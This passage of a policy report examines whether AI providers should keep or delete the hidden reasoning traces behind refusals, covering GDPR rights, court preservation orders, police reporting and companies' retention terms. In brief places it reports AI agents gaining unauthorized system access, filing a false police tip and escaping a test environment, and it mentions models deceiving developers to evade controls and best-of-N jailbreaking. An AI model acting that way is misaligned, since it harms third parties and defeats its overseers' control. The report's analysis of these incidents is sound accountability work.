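4. Which model wrote the blocks, and when? Don't assume that the newer protections cover blocks created before the repairs. If an old log is already public, take it down and replace any passwords or access keys that came up in the conversations, because other people may have copies.

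5. Who is the log for? A provider investigating a mistaken refusal may need the original blocks, so send them through its private support channel. A public bug report can usually do without them.

After cleaning the copy, the operator should open the file it will send and search for those field names, because software that displays conversations may hide the blocks while leaving them in the file. If nobody needs to resume a conversation, it is simpler to delete the blocks from its log when it ends, unless there is a legal reason to keep them.

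## What the law requires to be deleted or kept

The main privacy and AI laws don't mention reasoning traces, so providers have to work out how more general rules apply. In the EU, those rules favor deleting the trace behind an ordinary refusal once the provider has no specific use for it. Some rules also require keeping records, mostly for child sexual abuse material, lawsuits and certain high-risk AI systems, but few clearly cover the raw trace.

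### When a trace is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person (Article 4(1)). It applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people in the EU, but not to someone running an open-weight model at home for private purposes. If a provider stores a trace with a user's account, the trace can relate to that user even if it contains no name.

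Personal data can include opinions about a person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held on this basis that an examiner's comments on an exam paper were the candidate's personal data. A model's guess that a toxicology student wants to poison a relative is a similar assessment of the student. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, personal data includes what a company infers about someone as well as what the person provided. The guidelines are on the website of Poland's regulator, UODO.

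Other parts of the trace may fall outside the GDPR. In *YS* (2014), the court held that the legal analysis in an immigration file was not itself the applicant's personal data, although the facts about the applicant were. By analogy, the student's question and the guess about a relative are personal data, but the wording of the chemical weapons rule and the list of compounds probably aren't. A strict regulator could still treat everything stored under the student's account as relating to the student.

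Encrypting a trace doesn't exempt the provider's copy from the GDPR, because the provider has the key. It is less clear whether the GDPR covers the encrypted block when it is held by a developer who can't read it. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal in one organization's hands and not in another's, depending on whether the holder can reasonably identify the person. But a developer who stores the block next to a user's name already knows who it is about, so it is safer to treat the block as personal data.

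### Guesses about health and crime

Unless an exception applies, Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using data that reveals such things as someone's health, sex life, religion or political opinions. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that the prohibition applies even if the information is wrong and the company was not looking for it. A model's mistaken guess that a user is suicidal could therefore be covered.

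The exceptions include explicit consent, legal claims and a substantial public interest set out in law. A company's "legitimate interest", the usual basis for security monitoring, isn't one of them. A provider that stores every trace to look for abuse will store some guesses about people's health, and it isn't obvious which exception would cover them. This is probably the weakest point in the legal case for keeping traces in bulk.

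In July, the European Union amended its AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which lets more companies use sensitive data to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary. A provider might rely on the regulation to check whether a model refuses people of one religion more often, but it doesn't permit a general archive.

Article 10 restricts data about criminal convictions and offenses even more tightly. A private company generally needs a specific EU or national law to use such data. It is unsettled whether Article 10 covers a model's speculation about a crime that hasn't happened. If it does, a provider may have no legal basis for storing thousands of these guesses. If it doesn't, the guesses are still personal data, and the GDPR's accuracy rule is another reason to label them as the model's speculation.

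### Reasons and time limits for keeping a trace

Every use of personal data needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. Answering a user's question usually falls under the contract with the user. For abuse monitoring, a provider would normally claim a legitimate interest. It must identify that interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against the user's rights. The user can object under Article 21.

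Article 5 also requires minimization, which means using no more data than the purpose needs, and storage limitation, which means keeping it in identifiable form no longer than the purpose needs. The GDPR sets no fixed period, so providers choose their own and must be able to justify them.

A provider has to justify each purpose separately. The hypothetical provider could study its model's mistaken refusals with a random sample of 500 traces a day, so that purpose wouldn't justify keeping the other 49,500. Looking for dangerous users might justify keeping flagged conversations for longer, but if the requests and scores are enough to find them, the provider has little reason to keep the traces too.

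### What users can ask to see

Article 15 lets people obtain a copy of their personal data and find out why the company uses it, who has received it and how long the company plans to keep it. The EDPB (2025) says the aim is to let people check that the data is accurate and that the company is handling it lawfully.

A person entitled to a copy of their data isn't always entitled to the whole document that contains it. In a 2023 case, the Court of Justice required a faithful and intelligible reproduction of the data, and required extracts or whole documents only where the person needs them to exercise their rights. A provider could therefore copy out the sentences about the user and omit the rest of the trace. Sending the encrypted block wouldn't be enough, because the user can't read it. A reasoning summary might not be enough either, since the summarizer may have left out the guess the user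 most needs to challenge.

Under Article 15(4), the copy must not harm other people's rights, which include trade secrets. Providers would probably argue that releasing raw traces would help competitors distill their models. Inside Privacy's *CJEU Clarifies GDPR Rights on Automated Decision Making and Trade Secrets* describes a February 2025 case that limits this argument. A phone company had denied someone a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the assessment had used their data. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right of access.

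The right to an explanation applies to automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Refusing to answer one chat question will rarely qualify, but automatically banning someone from an account they need for work might.

Companies can also refuse abusive requests for personal data. In March 2026, the court held that even a first request can be excessive, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court Defines Limits to the GDPR Right of Access*. The case involved a man who subscribed to a shop's newsletter, asked for his data two weeks later and then sought damages. E+H's *Access, Abuse, Damages* notes that a first request is excessive only in exceptional circumstances, and that wrongly refusing access can itself lead to a claim for damages. A user who asks for data because they dislike an AI's refusal and want to know the reason is not abusing the right of access on those grounds alone.

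When a business builds a product on a provider's API, a user's request about their personal data usually goes to the business, because the business decides what the data is for. The provider acts as the business's processor and has to help it respond. The business may hold the reasoning as an encrypted block that only the provider can read, so their contract should settle who decrypts it and how quickly. The provider may be separately responsible for logs it keeps for its own purposes.

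### What users can ask to delete

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can have their data erased when the company no longer needs it, has no legal basis for it, or can't show an overriding reason to keep it after the person objects. The company can still keep data in some cases, for example when it needs the data for legal claims or when EU or national law requires it.

The exception for legal duties doesn't cover duties under US law. An American provider that has to preserve an EU user's trace for a US court would need another justification, probably the exception for legal claims. It should also keep only what the claim requires.

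The GDPR has no exception for backups, so a provider needs a way to keep deleted traces from coming back when it restores a backup. Article 19 also requires the provider to tell recipients of the traces, such as a developer with an encrypted copy, about the erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

### What regulators have and haven't decided

As of December 2026, no EU court or privacy regulator appears to have ruled on whether a provider must disclose or erase hidden reasoning. The closest guidance comes from Spain's regulator, the AEPD, which published 71 pages on AI agents in 2026. Law firms' accounts of it support both keeping and deleting reasoning:

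- Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* notes that logged reasoning can help a company trace where personal data came from and how it was used.
- Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* reports that access, correction and erasure rights can extend to an agent's memories and logs, and that excessive logs create risks of their own.
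- According to Pearl Cohen, the AEPD lists both insufficient control over the chain of thought and excessive retention as threats.
- NAVEX's *A closer look at Spain’s agentic AI and data protection guidance* adds that the AEPD advises a "no log" or zero-retention policy for components, including language models, that a company uses for several different purposes.

The guidance is about agents that act over time and build up memories, so it applies to a chat refusal only by analogy. But if users' rights cover an agent's logs, it is hard to see why they would exclude a log of reasoning.

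Earlier disputes concerned a model's answers or the model itself, rather than stored traces. *Generative AI and Data Protection* describes a complaint in Austria by the privacy group noyb about false information that ChatGPT gave about a person, which OpenAI did not correct. VISCHER's *The right of access to large language models* reports the Hamburg regulator's view that a model contains no personal data, so people have no right of access to its contents. Even if that view is right, a provider can't rely on it for stored traces, which are ordinary text files outside the model.

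The GDPR may change. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Commission had proposed taking pseudonymized data, in which codes replace names, out of the GDPR's scope. On October 21, the Council of the EU announced the governments' more cautious position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). It keeps the current definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymization, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February and then has to negotiate with the Council.

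The Commission also wants to let companies refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. An opinion on the proposal, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarizes, recommends basing refusals on whether the person intends to abuse the right of access instead. The difference could matter to someone who wants a trace as evidence for a lawsuit, which is a purpose other than data protection but not necessarily an abuse.

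### Duties to keep records

| Duty | Who has it | What they must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| US child abuse reporting law | Online services that file a report | The report's contents and accessible files that give context | One year |
| Court preservation order | The company named in the order | Whatever the order describes | Until the court ends it |
| EU AI Act logging rules | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Automatic logs under their control | At least six months, starting in 2027 or 2028 |
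| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | Unredacted versions of safety documents they publish with redactions | Five years |

Under section 2258A of the US criminal code, online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know about it. They don't have to search for it. Filing a report starts a preservation period, which Congress extended from 90 days to one year in 2024.

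The duty covers the contents of the report and reasonably accessible files that may give context about the material or the person. A reasoning trace could give such context. For example, if a user uploads an abusive image and asks the model to edit it, the model might note in its reasoning that the user seems to know the child, then refuse in one sentence. The law doesn't mention reasoning traces, but a cautious provider would preserve that one with its report and restrict access to it. If the provider discarded the trace before learning of the image, it has no trace to preserve. A refused text request may not involve any apparent abuse material, so not every such refusal starts the one-year period.

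Since December 2, 2026, the EU has instead banned AI systems that lack adequate safeguards and foreseeably generate such material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The preamble to the July amendment gives refusal training and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. Records of refusals could help a provider show that its safeguards work. But under the preamble, misuse reporting should be "in full compliance with Union privacy and data protection law", so it doesn't support an unlimited archive.

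**Court orders.** A US court can require a company to keep data it would normally delete. In May 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve its chat logs in The New York Times' copyright lawsuit. OpenAI objected that this endangered users' privacy, but a district judge left the order in place in June (Law360, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20M User Logs, Judge Orders*, 2025).

Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ended the preservation order on October 9. OpenAI no longer had to preserve new "output log data" from September 26 onward, but it still had to keep some data, including the logs it had already saved. According to TechRound, the document has "Stipulation and Order" in its title, which means the parties had agreed to it.

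The newspapers could still demand the saved logs. In November 2025, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reported that Wang had ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized logs. OpenAI had proposed to search the logs and produce only conversations that involved the newspapers. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected that plan, and that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision and dismissed the privacy objection. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

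The phrase "output log data" doesn't make clear whether the hidden reasoning is included. The companies charge for reasoning as output, but the lawsuit is about copyrighted text that reached users. A provider facing similar wording should ask the court to clarify it before deleting anything.

The case also shows that a provider can't guarantee a deletion date for data it stores. OpenAI told customers with zero data retention that the order didn't affect them, because it had no stored logs of theirs to preserve. Even without an order, a company in the US has to keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. It can delete traces on a routine schedule before then, but starting to delete them after a complaint arrives could lead to penalties.

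**High-risk AI systems in the EU.** The EU AI Act's logging rules apply to systems it classifies as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. An ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk just because it sometimes refuses dangerous requests. *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to record events that help identify risks and monitor how the systems are working. Companies that use these systems must keep the automatic logs for at least six months, as appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* explains. Article 19 sets the same minimum for logs that providers control.

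Under the July amendment, these rules start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Article 12 refers to "events" and doesn't mention reasoning. If a hiring system refuses to score an applicant, a record of the time, the input and the refusal might be enough to comply. A regulator could argue that nobody can trace the cause of the refusal without the reasoning, and the technical standards that might settle this are late.

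**California's SB 53**, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A trace might be the main evidence of such deception, but SB 53 sets no retention period for traces or user conversations. It does require developers to keep information they redact from published safety documents for five years, but this would cover a trace only if a developer had quoted it in one of those documents and then redacted it.

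### Warning the police

None of these duties would have required OpenAI to tell the police about the user who later killed eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. Bélisle-Pipon (2026), in *The Tumbler Ridge Tragedy Reveals Canada’s AI Regulation Failure*, recounts that eight months before the attack, OpenAI's automated review flagged the user's account over scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees knew, and some wanted to contact the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it to the police.

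According to paNOW, OpenAI said it had not reported the messages to the police because it had not identified credible or imminent planning. Two weeks after the attack, the company announced that its revised policy would have sent them to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). So whether it reported them had depended on a threshold that the company chose for itself.

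In June, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’*, 2026). British Columbia welcomed the bill but wanted more, and by September the province's attorney general was asking for a change to the Criminal Code (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). After media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge shooter, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the fall, but it was unclear whether he meant C-34 or a separate law (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

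US courts may be the first to require AI companies to warn the police about dangerous users. NetNewsLedger's *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (2026) reports a lawsuit in California alleging that OpenAI should have alerted the police to warning signs in a user's conversations. Existing US law allows online services to share messages with the authorities in an emergency that threatens someone's life, but does not require them to.

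Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to promptly inform the authorities when they learn of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. It isn't settled whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service, or whether a model's guess about a user is enough to raise a suspicion.

The main objection to a reporting duty is that companies know too little about their users. CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* points out that the police in Tumbler Ridge knew about the shooter's mental health crises and the guns in the home, while OpenAI had only the chats. It predicts that a legal duty would push companies to report ambiguous cases, which the police would then have to sort through. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor quoted in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be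 simple* (2026), thinks a reporting law is possible but calls reporting every suspicion "just not workable".

The invented provider would send the police about 182,000 harmless cases a year if the law required it to refer every user that its request-only classifier flagged. Under the same assumptions, adding the traces would reduce that to about 55,000. Traces could make a reporting duty less intrusive for innocent users if they improve accuracy as much as the example assumes. But a model's guess should never be the only ground for a referral, because it isn't independent evidence.

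### Traces as evidence

The argument for keeping traces as evidence covers more than dangerous users. In a November article in Lawfare, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that AI companies shouldn't make their models more capable if that makes the models harder to scrutinize. They begin with incidents from 2026 in which OpenAI's agents gained unauthorized access to systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI, Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini escaped a testing environment and hacked several companies.

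Such cases are hard to prosecute because criminal law usually requires proof that someone acted knowingly or willfully. Just Security describes the resulting gap, in which an AI system causes real damage but there is no obvious person to punish. A trace can't show what an executive knew, but it can help show whether a model pursued a harmful goal or caused harm by accident. Stored traces full of ignored warnings could also show that the company had reason to act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* notes that the reasoning may contain signs of intent that training has discouraged in the answers.

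Companies also have a reason to discard traces, since nobody can use a deleted trace against them. A provider that deletes traces after a fixed period, under a rule it wrote before any dispute, can defend its deletions more easily than one that decides case by case.

Privacy advocates see the same archive as a danger to users. JCCF (2026), a Canadian civil liberties group, argues that the proposals made after Tumbler Ridge, together with a separate bill to widen the state's access to personal data, would put people's private conversations with AI under surveillance. It sees this as a threat to the Charter rights to privacy and free expression. The Logic adds that chatbot conversations are much more intimate than the social media posts that earlier Canadian bills mainly covered. A trace adds the model's inferences about possible wrongdoing to those conversations, and investigators could obtain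 it from the provider with a warrant.

The privacy argument is stronger for refusals, because declining a question in a chat usually causes no damage that needs explaining. A provider could keep traces from agents that caused an incident and still delete those from most chat refusals.

Courts would also have to decide how much a trace proves. In the US, the hearsay rule covers statements by people, so lawyers would more likely argue about whether a trace is authentic and reliable. Reliability could be hard to establish for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which can write about sunlight on a desk while solving an unrelated problem. A reasoning summary would be even weaker evidence because a second model wrote it.

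### A request for a copy, then deletion

Suppose a woman in Lyon asks a chatbot to find the home address of a former colleague, Paul Martin. She writes that he got her fired and that she has been treated for depression since. The model refuses. Its reasoning trace repeats these details, suggests that she may want to attack Martin, discusses a rule on stalking and outlines two ways of finding someone's address. It also adds that a Paul Martin once went bankrupt. A classifier flags the chat, and a reviewer records that there is no sign of planned violence.

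On March 1 she asks the provider to send her a copy of everything about the chat and then delete the data. The provider has until April 1 to respond, or until June 1 if the request is complex and it tells her about the delay by April 1. It should send the copy before deleting anything. The table shows a reasonable response, although no authority has confirmed how the rules apply to the trace.

| Record | What she gets | What happens after she asks for deletion |
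|---|---|---|
| Her messages and the refusal | All of it, including Martin's name, which she supplied | The provider deletes it |
| Sentences in the trace about her, including the guess | The exact sentences, probably as extracts | The provider deletes them |
| The stalking rule and the two search methods | Probably nothing | The provider may keep them if nothing links them to her or Martin |
| The remark about a bankruptcy | Nothing, because it concerns Martin or someone else with his name | The provider deletes it |
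| The classifier score and reviewer's note | The parts about her, without the reviewer's name | The provider deletes them unless it has a specific reason to keep them |
| A record of her two requests | Confirmation of what the provider did | The provider keeps it for a limited time, as proof that it complied |

Embarrassment is not a strong reason for the provider to withhold the guess, and neither is a wish to hide how the model judges people. The guess is an opinion about her that could have led to a ban, and she can't challenge it without seeing it. National law may allow the provider to withhold it if disclosure would interfere with a criminal investigation, but the reviewer found nothing to investigate.

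The answer would be different if she had written that she was driving to Martin's street that night with a knife. The provider might then have an overriding reason to keep the conversation, and might already have called the police. It could keep her messages, the reviewer's note and any relevant lines of the trace as evidence, restrict access to them and tell her that it had refused part of her request. Keeping the sentence about her depression would be harder to justify.

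Martin has rights over this data too, but he doesn't know that it exists. If he asked for everything the provider held about him, the provider might be unable to tell which Paul Martin the chat concerned. The EDPB's guidelines let a company refuse access if it can't identify the person's data, unless the person provides more information. Martin could supply the woman's name, but searching her account could reveal her private conversations to him. If the provider had already deleted the chat at her request, it would have nothing to give him, even if he needed the chat to apply for a restraining order.

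## Choosing a retention period

If the woman in Lyon had never asked for deletion, the provider would have kept her chat for as long as its retention schedule allowed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish such schedules, which set no special period for refusals and rarely mention the model's reasoning.

Disk space is cheap, so the main drawback of keeping traces longer is that a thief, a court or a careless employee can get at more of them. Most refusal traces should probably be deleted within weeks.

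### Refused requests and flagged requests

A model can refuse a request that no classifier flags, as might happen with the toxicology student's question. A classifier can also flag a conversation in which the model answered everything, for instance when forty harmless-looking questions about a company's network add up to a plan for a break-in.

In the monitoring example, the invented provider's request-only classifier flagged 579 refusals a day. If it also flagged one in 10,000 of the 9.95 million requests that the model answers, that would add about 1,000 a day, and most flagged records would come from answered requests.

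According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps inputs and outputs for up to two years, and classifier scores for up to seven, if its automated systems flag a chat as violating its usage policy. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* lists the same periods for business customers. Refused requests that aren't flagged are kept for the ordinary period.

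OpenAI keeps all API logs for up to 30 days, and longer if that is reasonably necessary to prevent harm. By contrast, for most Gemini models in its cloud service, Google logs a prompt for abuse monitoring only after a classifier detects suspicious activity. In the consumer Gemini app, the longest stated period applies to chats that a person has reviewed. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that the company keeps these chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

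It is harder to tell which retention period applies when a filter refuses a request, because the filter acts on a classifier's score. Anthropic doesn't say in its two articles whether every such block also counts as a flag. If it does, a chemist's ordinary question could be kept for two years because the filter blocked it.

### What the companies publish

The table shows the main terms for consumer accounts, API or cloud customers, and customers with zero data retention. The ChatGPT figures come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and two of the zero-retention rows draw on Anthropic's *API and data retention* and Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

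| Account | Ordinary period | Flagged content | Who may read it | Does the text mention hidden reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer | Up to 30 days after the user deletes the chat | Up to 2 years; scores up to 7 years | Not stated | No, only "inputs and outputs" |
| Anthropic, API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years; scores up to 7 years | Not stated | No, only "inputs and outputs" |
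| Anthropic, zero data retention | No storage after the response | Up to 2 years | Not stated | Yes, "thinking" is an eligible feature |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Up to 30 days after the user deletes the chat | No figure; longer if security requires it | Staff may review flagged content | No, only "chats" |
| OpenAI, API | Abuse logs up to 30 days; saved responses at least 30 days | No figure; longer if needed to prevent harm | Staff may review flagged content | No, only "prompts and responses" |
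| OpenAI, zero data retention | No storage after processing | Images of suspected child abuse; no figure | Reviewers, for those images | No |
| Google, consumer Gemini app | 18 months by default; 72 hours if the user turns off activity saving | No figure; reviewed chats up to 3 years | Google's reviewers and contractors | Yes, "model thinking steps" |
| Google Cloud, most Gemini models | Up to 24 hours in a cache | Up to 90 days | Authorized employees | No, only "prompts" |
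| Google Cloud, zero data retention | None, if the customer turns off certain features | None, if the customer's contract exempts it from logging | Nobody, by default | No |

A "no" in the last column means that the text neither explicitly includes nor excludes the reasoning. Anthropic bills reasoning as output, so "outputs" could include it, but the word may have a different meaning in a privacy term. A business customer that cares about this should have its contract specify whether reasoning is covered.

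Even where the companies mention reasoning, they don't fully explain how long they keep it. Anthropic's list of features implies that it doesn't store reasoning for zero-retention customers after the response, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the two-year exception for flagged "inputs and outputs" includes reasoning. Google lists "model thinking steps" among the data it collects from Gemini users, but doesn't say whether it deletes them on the same schedule as the chat.

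For ordinary ChatGPT and Claude chats, the 30 days start only when the user deletes the chat. A refusal from 2024 may still be in someone's chat history, and the companies don't say whether they still have the raw trace behind it. But for temporary chats in ChatGPT, OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days and then has to delete it.

Two of Anthropic's pages also describe API retention differently. One says Anthropic deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days. The other says Anthropic doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. Both can be true, since "within 30 days" could include immediate deletion, but a cautious customer should plan for 30 days.

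Under separate terms for Google Workspace, Google's office software, business administrators can keep Gemini app conversations for up to 36 months, with a default of 18. Google promises that no person will review this content without permission. It mentions only "prompts and responses", so it is again unclear whether the reasoning is covered.

### What zero data retention leaves behind

All three companies make exceptions to zero data retention. Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for up to two years even when a customer has zero data retention, and it also keeps the classifier results. A bank might therefore have only its flagged refusals stored at Anthropic, and those could be among its most sensitive.

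The term also doesn't cover some features. Anthropic's batch service, which processes many requests together, keeps data for 29 days. Google's customers have to change several settings themselves. Its Interactions API stores conversations unless the developer turns storage off, and many Gemini models can write cached data to disk for up to 24 hours. Anyone who connects Gemini to Google Maps also has to accept 30 days of storage for prompts and output.

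OpenAI can require storage for particular models and customers by withdrawing zero retention after written notice. Under its Safety Retention arrangement, it may then keep content that its classifiers flag and let people review it. Under its Private Retention arrangement, it keeps encrypted content on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

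On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even for businesses that had negotiated zero retention. It set out the rule in "Data retention practices for Mythos-class models", since renamed *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The rule also applies when customers use the models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Customers using other Claude models keep their earlier terms.

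Anthropic's main reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, someone rewords the same request hundreds of times, hoping the model will answer one version. Most versions may be refused, so the stored refusals could be most of the evidence. But the requests alone would probably reveal the pattern, because the variations are in their wording. Anthropic also cites espionage, data extortion and the theft of customers' login credentials.

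By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the conversations stored under the rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after it has been flagged, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and get a log of who has had access.

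Some of these promises were stronger in June. The forum user lebovic reposted the original article in *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*. The article said that reviewers' tools prevented exporting, copying or downloading, and that access was allowed only after a flag for potential serious harm or at the customer's written request. By July, Anthropic had removed the sentence about the tools and described a flag as just one example of a reason for access.

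The exception to deletion also changed. In June it covered data in a safety investigation, while the later text covers anything an automated system has flagged. Flags are probably much more common than investigations, so the change could affect many more harmless users. *Covered Models* still has the narrower wording. The June and July articles also referred to a technical white paper on the threats to stored data and the privacy controls, but the current article doesn't mention it. Anthropic may not have weakened any controls, but a customer that relied on the old wording should ask for it in a contract.

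Anthropic predicted in its August risk report, according to Axios, that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned businesses that using these models would void their zero-retention agreements for that traffic, with no way to opt out. Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft had limited its employees' use of the model a day after its release. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* describes the worry that an investigation of flagged data could expose company secrets to a rival.

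The original article included statements of support from the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe. But Anthropic acknowledged in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September, that many businesses found the rule difficult. They had to notify their own customers and update contracts because another company would hold their data. Some also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so Anthropic's reviewers might not be allowed to read them.

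The GDPR allows storage that a company can justify, but a customer still has to justify it to its own regulators. Willing (2026) overstates the rule in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* by writing that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR's requirements.

Less than three months after the 30-day rule began, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a replacement for eligible customers. The customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software still looks for patterns across a rolling window of traffic, but it sends flags to the customer, whose staff can review them. Anthropic also offered eligible customers temporary zero retention on the Fable models until the system was ready. The 30-day rule still applies to everyone else.

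The replacement suggests that a provider can monitor across conversations without holding the text. Anthropic's explanations don't include how many attacks it caught by storing conversations for 30 days, so outsiders can't tell whether storing them for a week would have caught nearly as many.

Customers who use Claude through Google should also check where their data goes. Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google's cloud, while Google says customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 must enable sharing it with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Anthropic may be able to examine the data without moving it, but neither company explains this.

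### The size of the store

After the first full retention period, the provider deletes as many traces each day as it adds, so the number stored stays at the number added each day multiplied by the retention period in days. The invented provider adds 50,000 traces a day, at about 6 kilobytes each.

| Rule | Traces in storage | Disk space |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every trace for 30 days | 1.5 million | 9 gigabytes |
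| Keep flagged traces for two years and the rest for 30 days | 1.9 million | 11 gigabytes |
| Keep every trace for two years | 36.5 million | About 220 gigabytes |

Even the largest store would fit on a laptop, but a thief who copied it would get 24 times as many traces as from the 30-day store. A longer period also puts more traces within the scope of a court order or access request.

Keeping only the flagged traces for two years avoids most of that exposure, but most of the people whose traces are kept are harmless. At 579 flags a day, the provider would have about 423,000 flagged traces after two years, and about 364,000 of them would be false alarms.

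If the provider kept scores for seven years, it would eventually have about 1.5 million of them, 1.3 million from harmless requests. If it deleted the text after two years, it would keep each score for another five with no way to check whether the classifier had been right. It would be fairer to delete the score with the text, or to keep it only if a person had confirmed the misuse.

### A sample schedule

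The hypothetical provider in the schedule below keeps every refusal for 14 days so that users can appeal and reviewers can read flagged cases. After that, it keeps only what it has a specific reason to keep. These periods are judgment calls, and a provider with slower reviewers might need 30 days.

| Type of refusal | Trigger | What the provider keeps, and for how long | Who may read it | Deletion check |
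|---|---|---|---|---|
| A filter blocks the request before any reasoning | The block | The request and policy category, for 14 days | A reviewer, if the user appeals | Count records older than 14 days every night; the total should be zero |
| The model refuses and nobody flags it | The refusal | The full record, including the trace, for 14 days | Monitoring software; a reviewer, if the user appeals | The same nightly count |
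| A refusal falls in the random 1% sample | Selection on the day of the refusal | A copy of the trace with names replaced, for 90 days | Researchers who can't see the account | Search the copies for names, then count expired ones weekly |
| The user appeals | The appeal | The full record, until 30 days after the decision | The reviewer handling the appeal | List closed appeals that still have a trace attached |
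| A classifier flags it but a reviewer finds no misuse | The reviewer's decision | The record for the rest of the 14 days; the provider deletes the flag and score immediately | The reviewer | Confirm that the account no longer shows the flag |
| A reviewer confirms serious misuse | The confirmation | The request, the answer and the relevant lines of the trace, for two years | Named investigators, with a log of each access | A second person checks the case file when it expires |
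| A law or court order requires storage | The report or order | Only what the duty covers, until it ends | Lawyers and named staff | Lawyers confirm every three months that the duty still applies |

The 14-day store would contain 700,000 refusals, and the random sample would add 45,000 traces. If the provider got 500 appeals a day and decided each within a week, appeals would add at most 18,500 more. Confirmed misuse, at 80 cases a day, would add 58,400 files over two years. The total would be roughly 820,000 records, a little over half as many as under the flat 30-day rule, even though the provider would keep confirmed cases much longer.

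A provider worried about slow attacks could keep the requests and scores for 30 days and still delete the traces after 14.

The schedule for flagged cases depends on having enough people to read them. At five minutes a case, the 579 daily flags need six full-time reviewers. If the provider hires three, the queue grows by about 290 cases a day, and after 14 days the provider has to either delete unread cases or keep them past its own deadline. It could allow one extension to 30 days and then delete whatever nobody has read, so that a staff shortage doesn't lead it to keep cases indefinitely.

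### How schedules fail

Backups can keep traces past their deletion date. Suppose the provider makes a backup every night and keeps each one for 30 days. A trace that it deletes on day 14 is still in the previous night's backup, so a copy survives until about day 44. The provider would then have copies of about 2.2 million traces, three times as many as it would without backups. OpenAI says its backups may keep files from business versions of ChatGPT for up to 30 days after the files become inactive.

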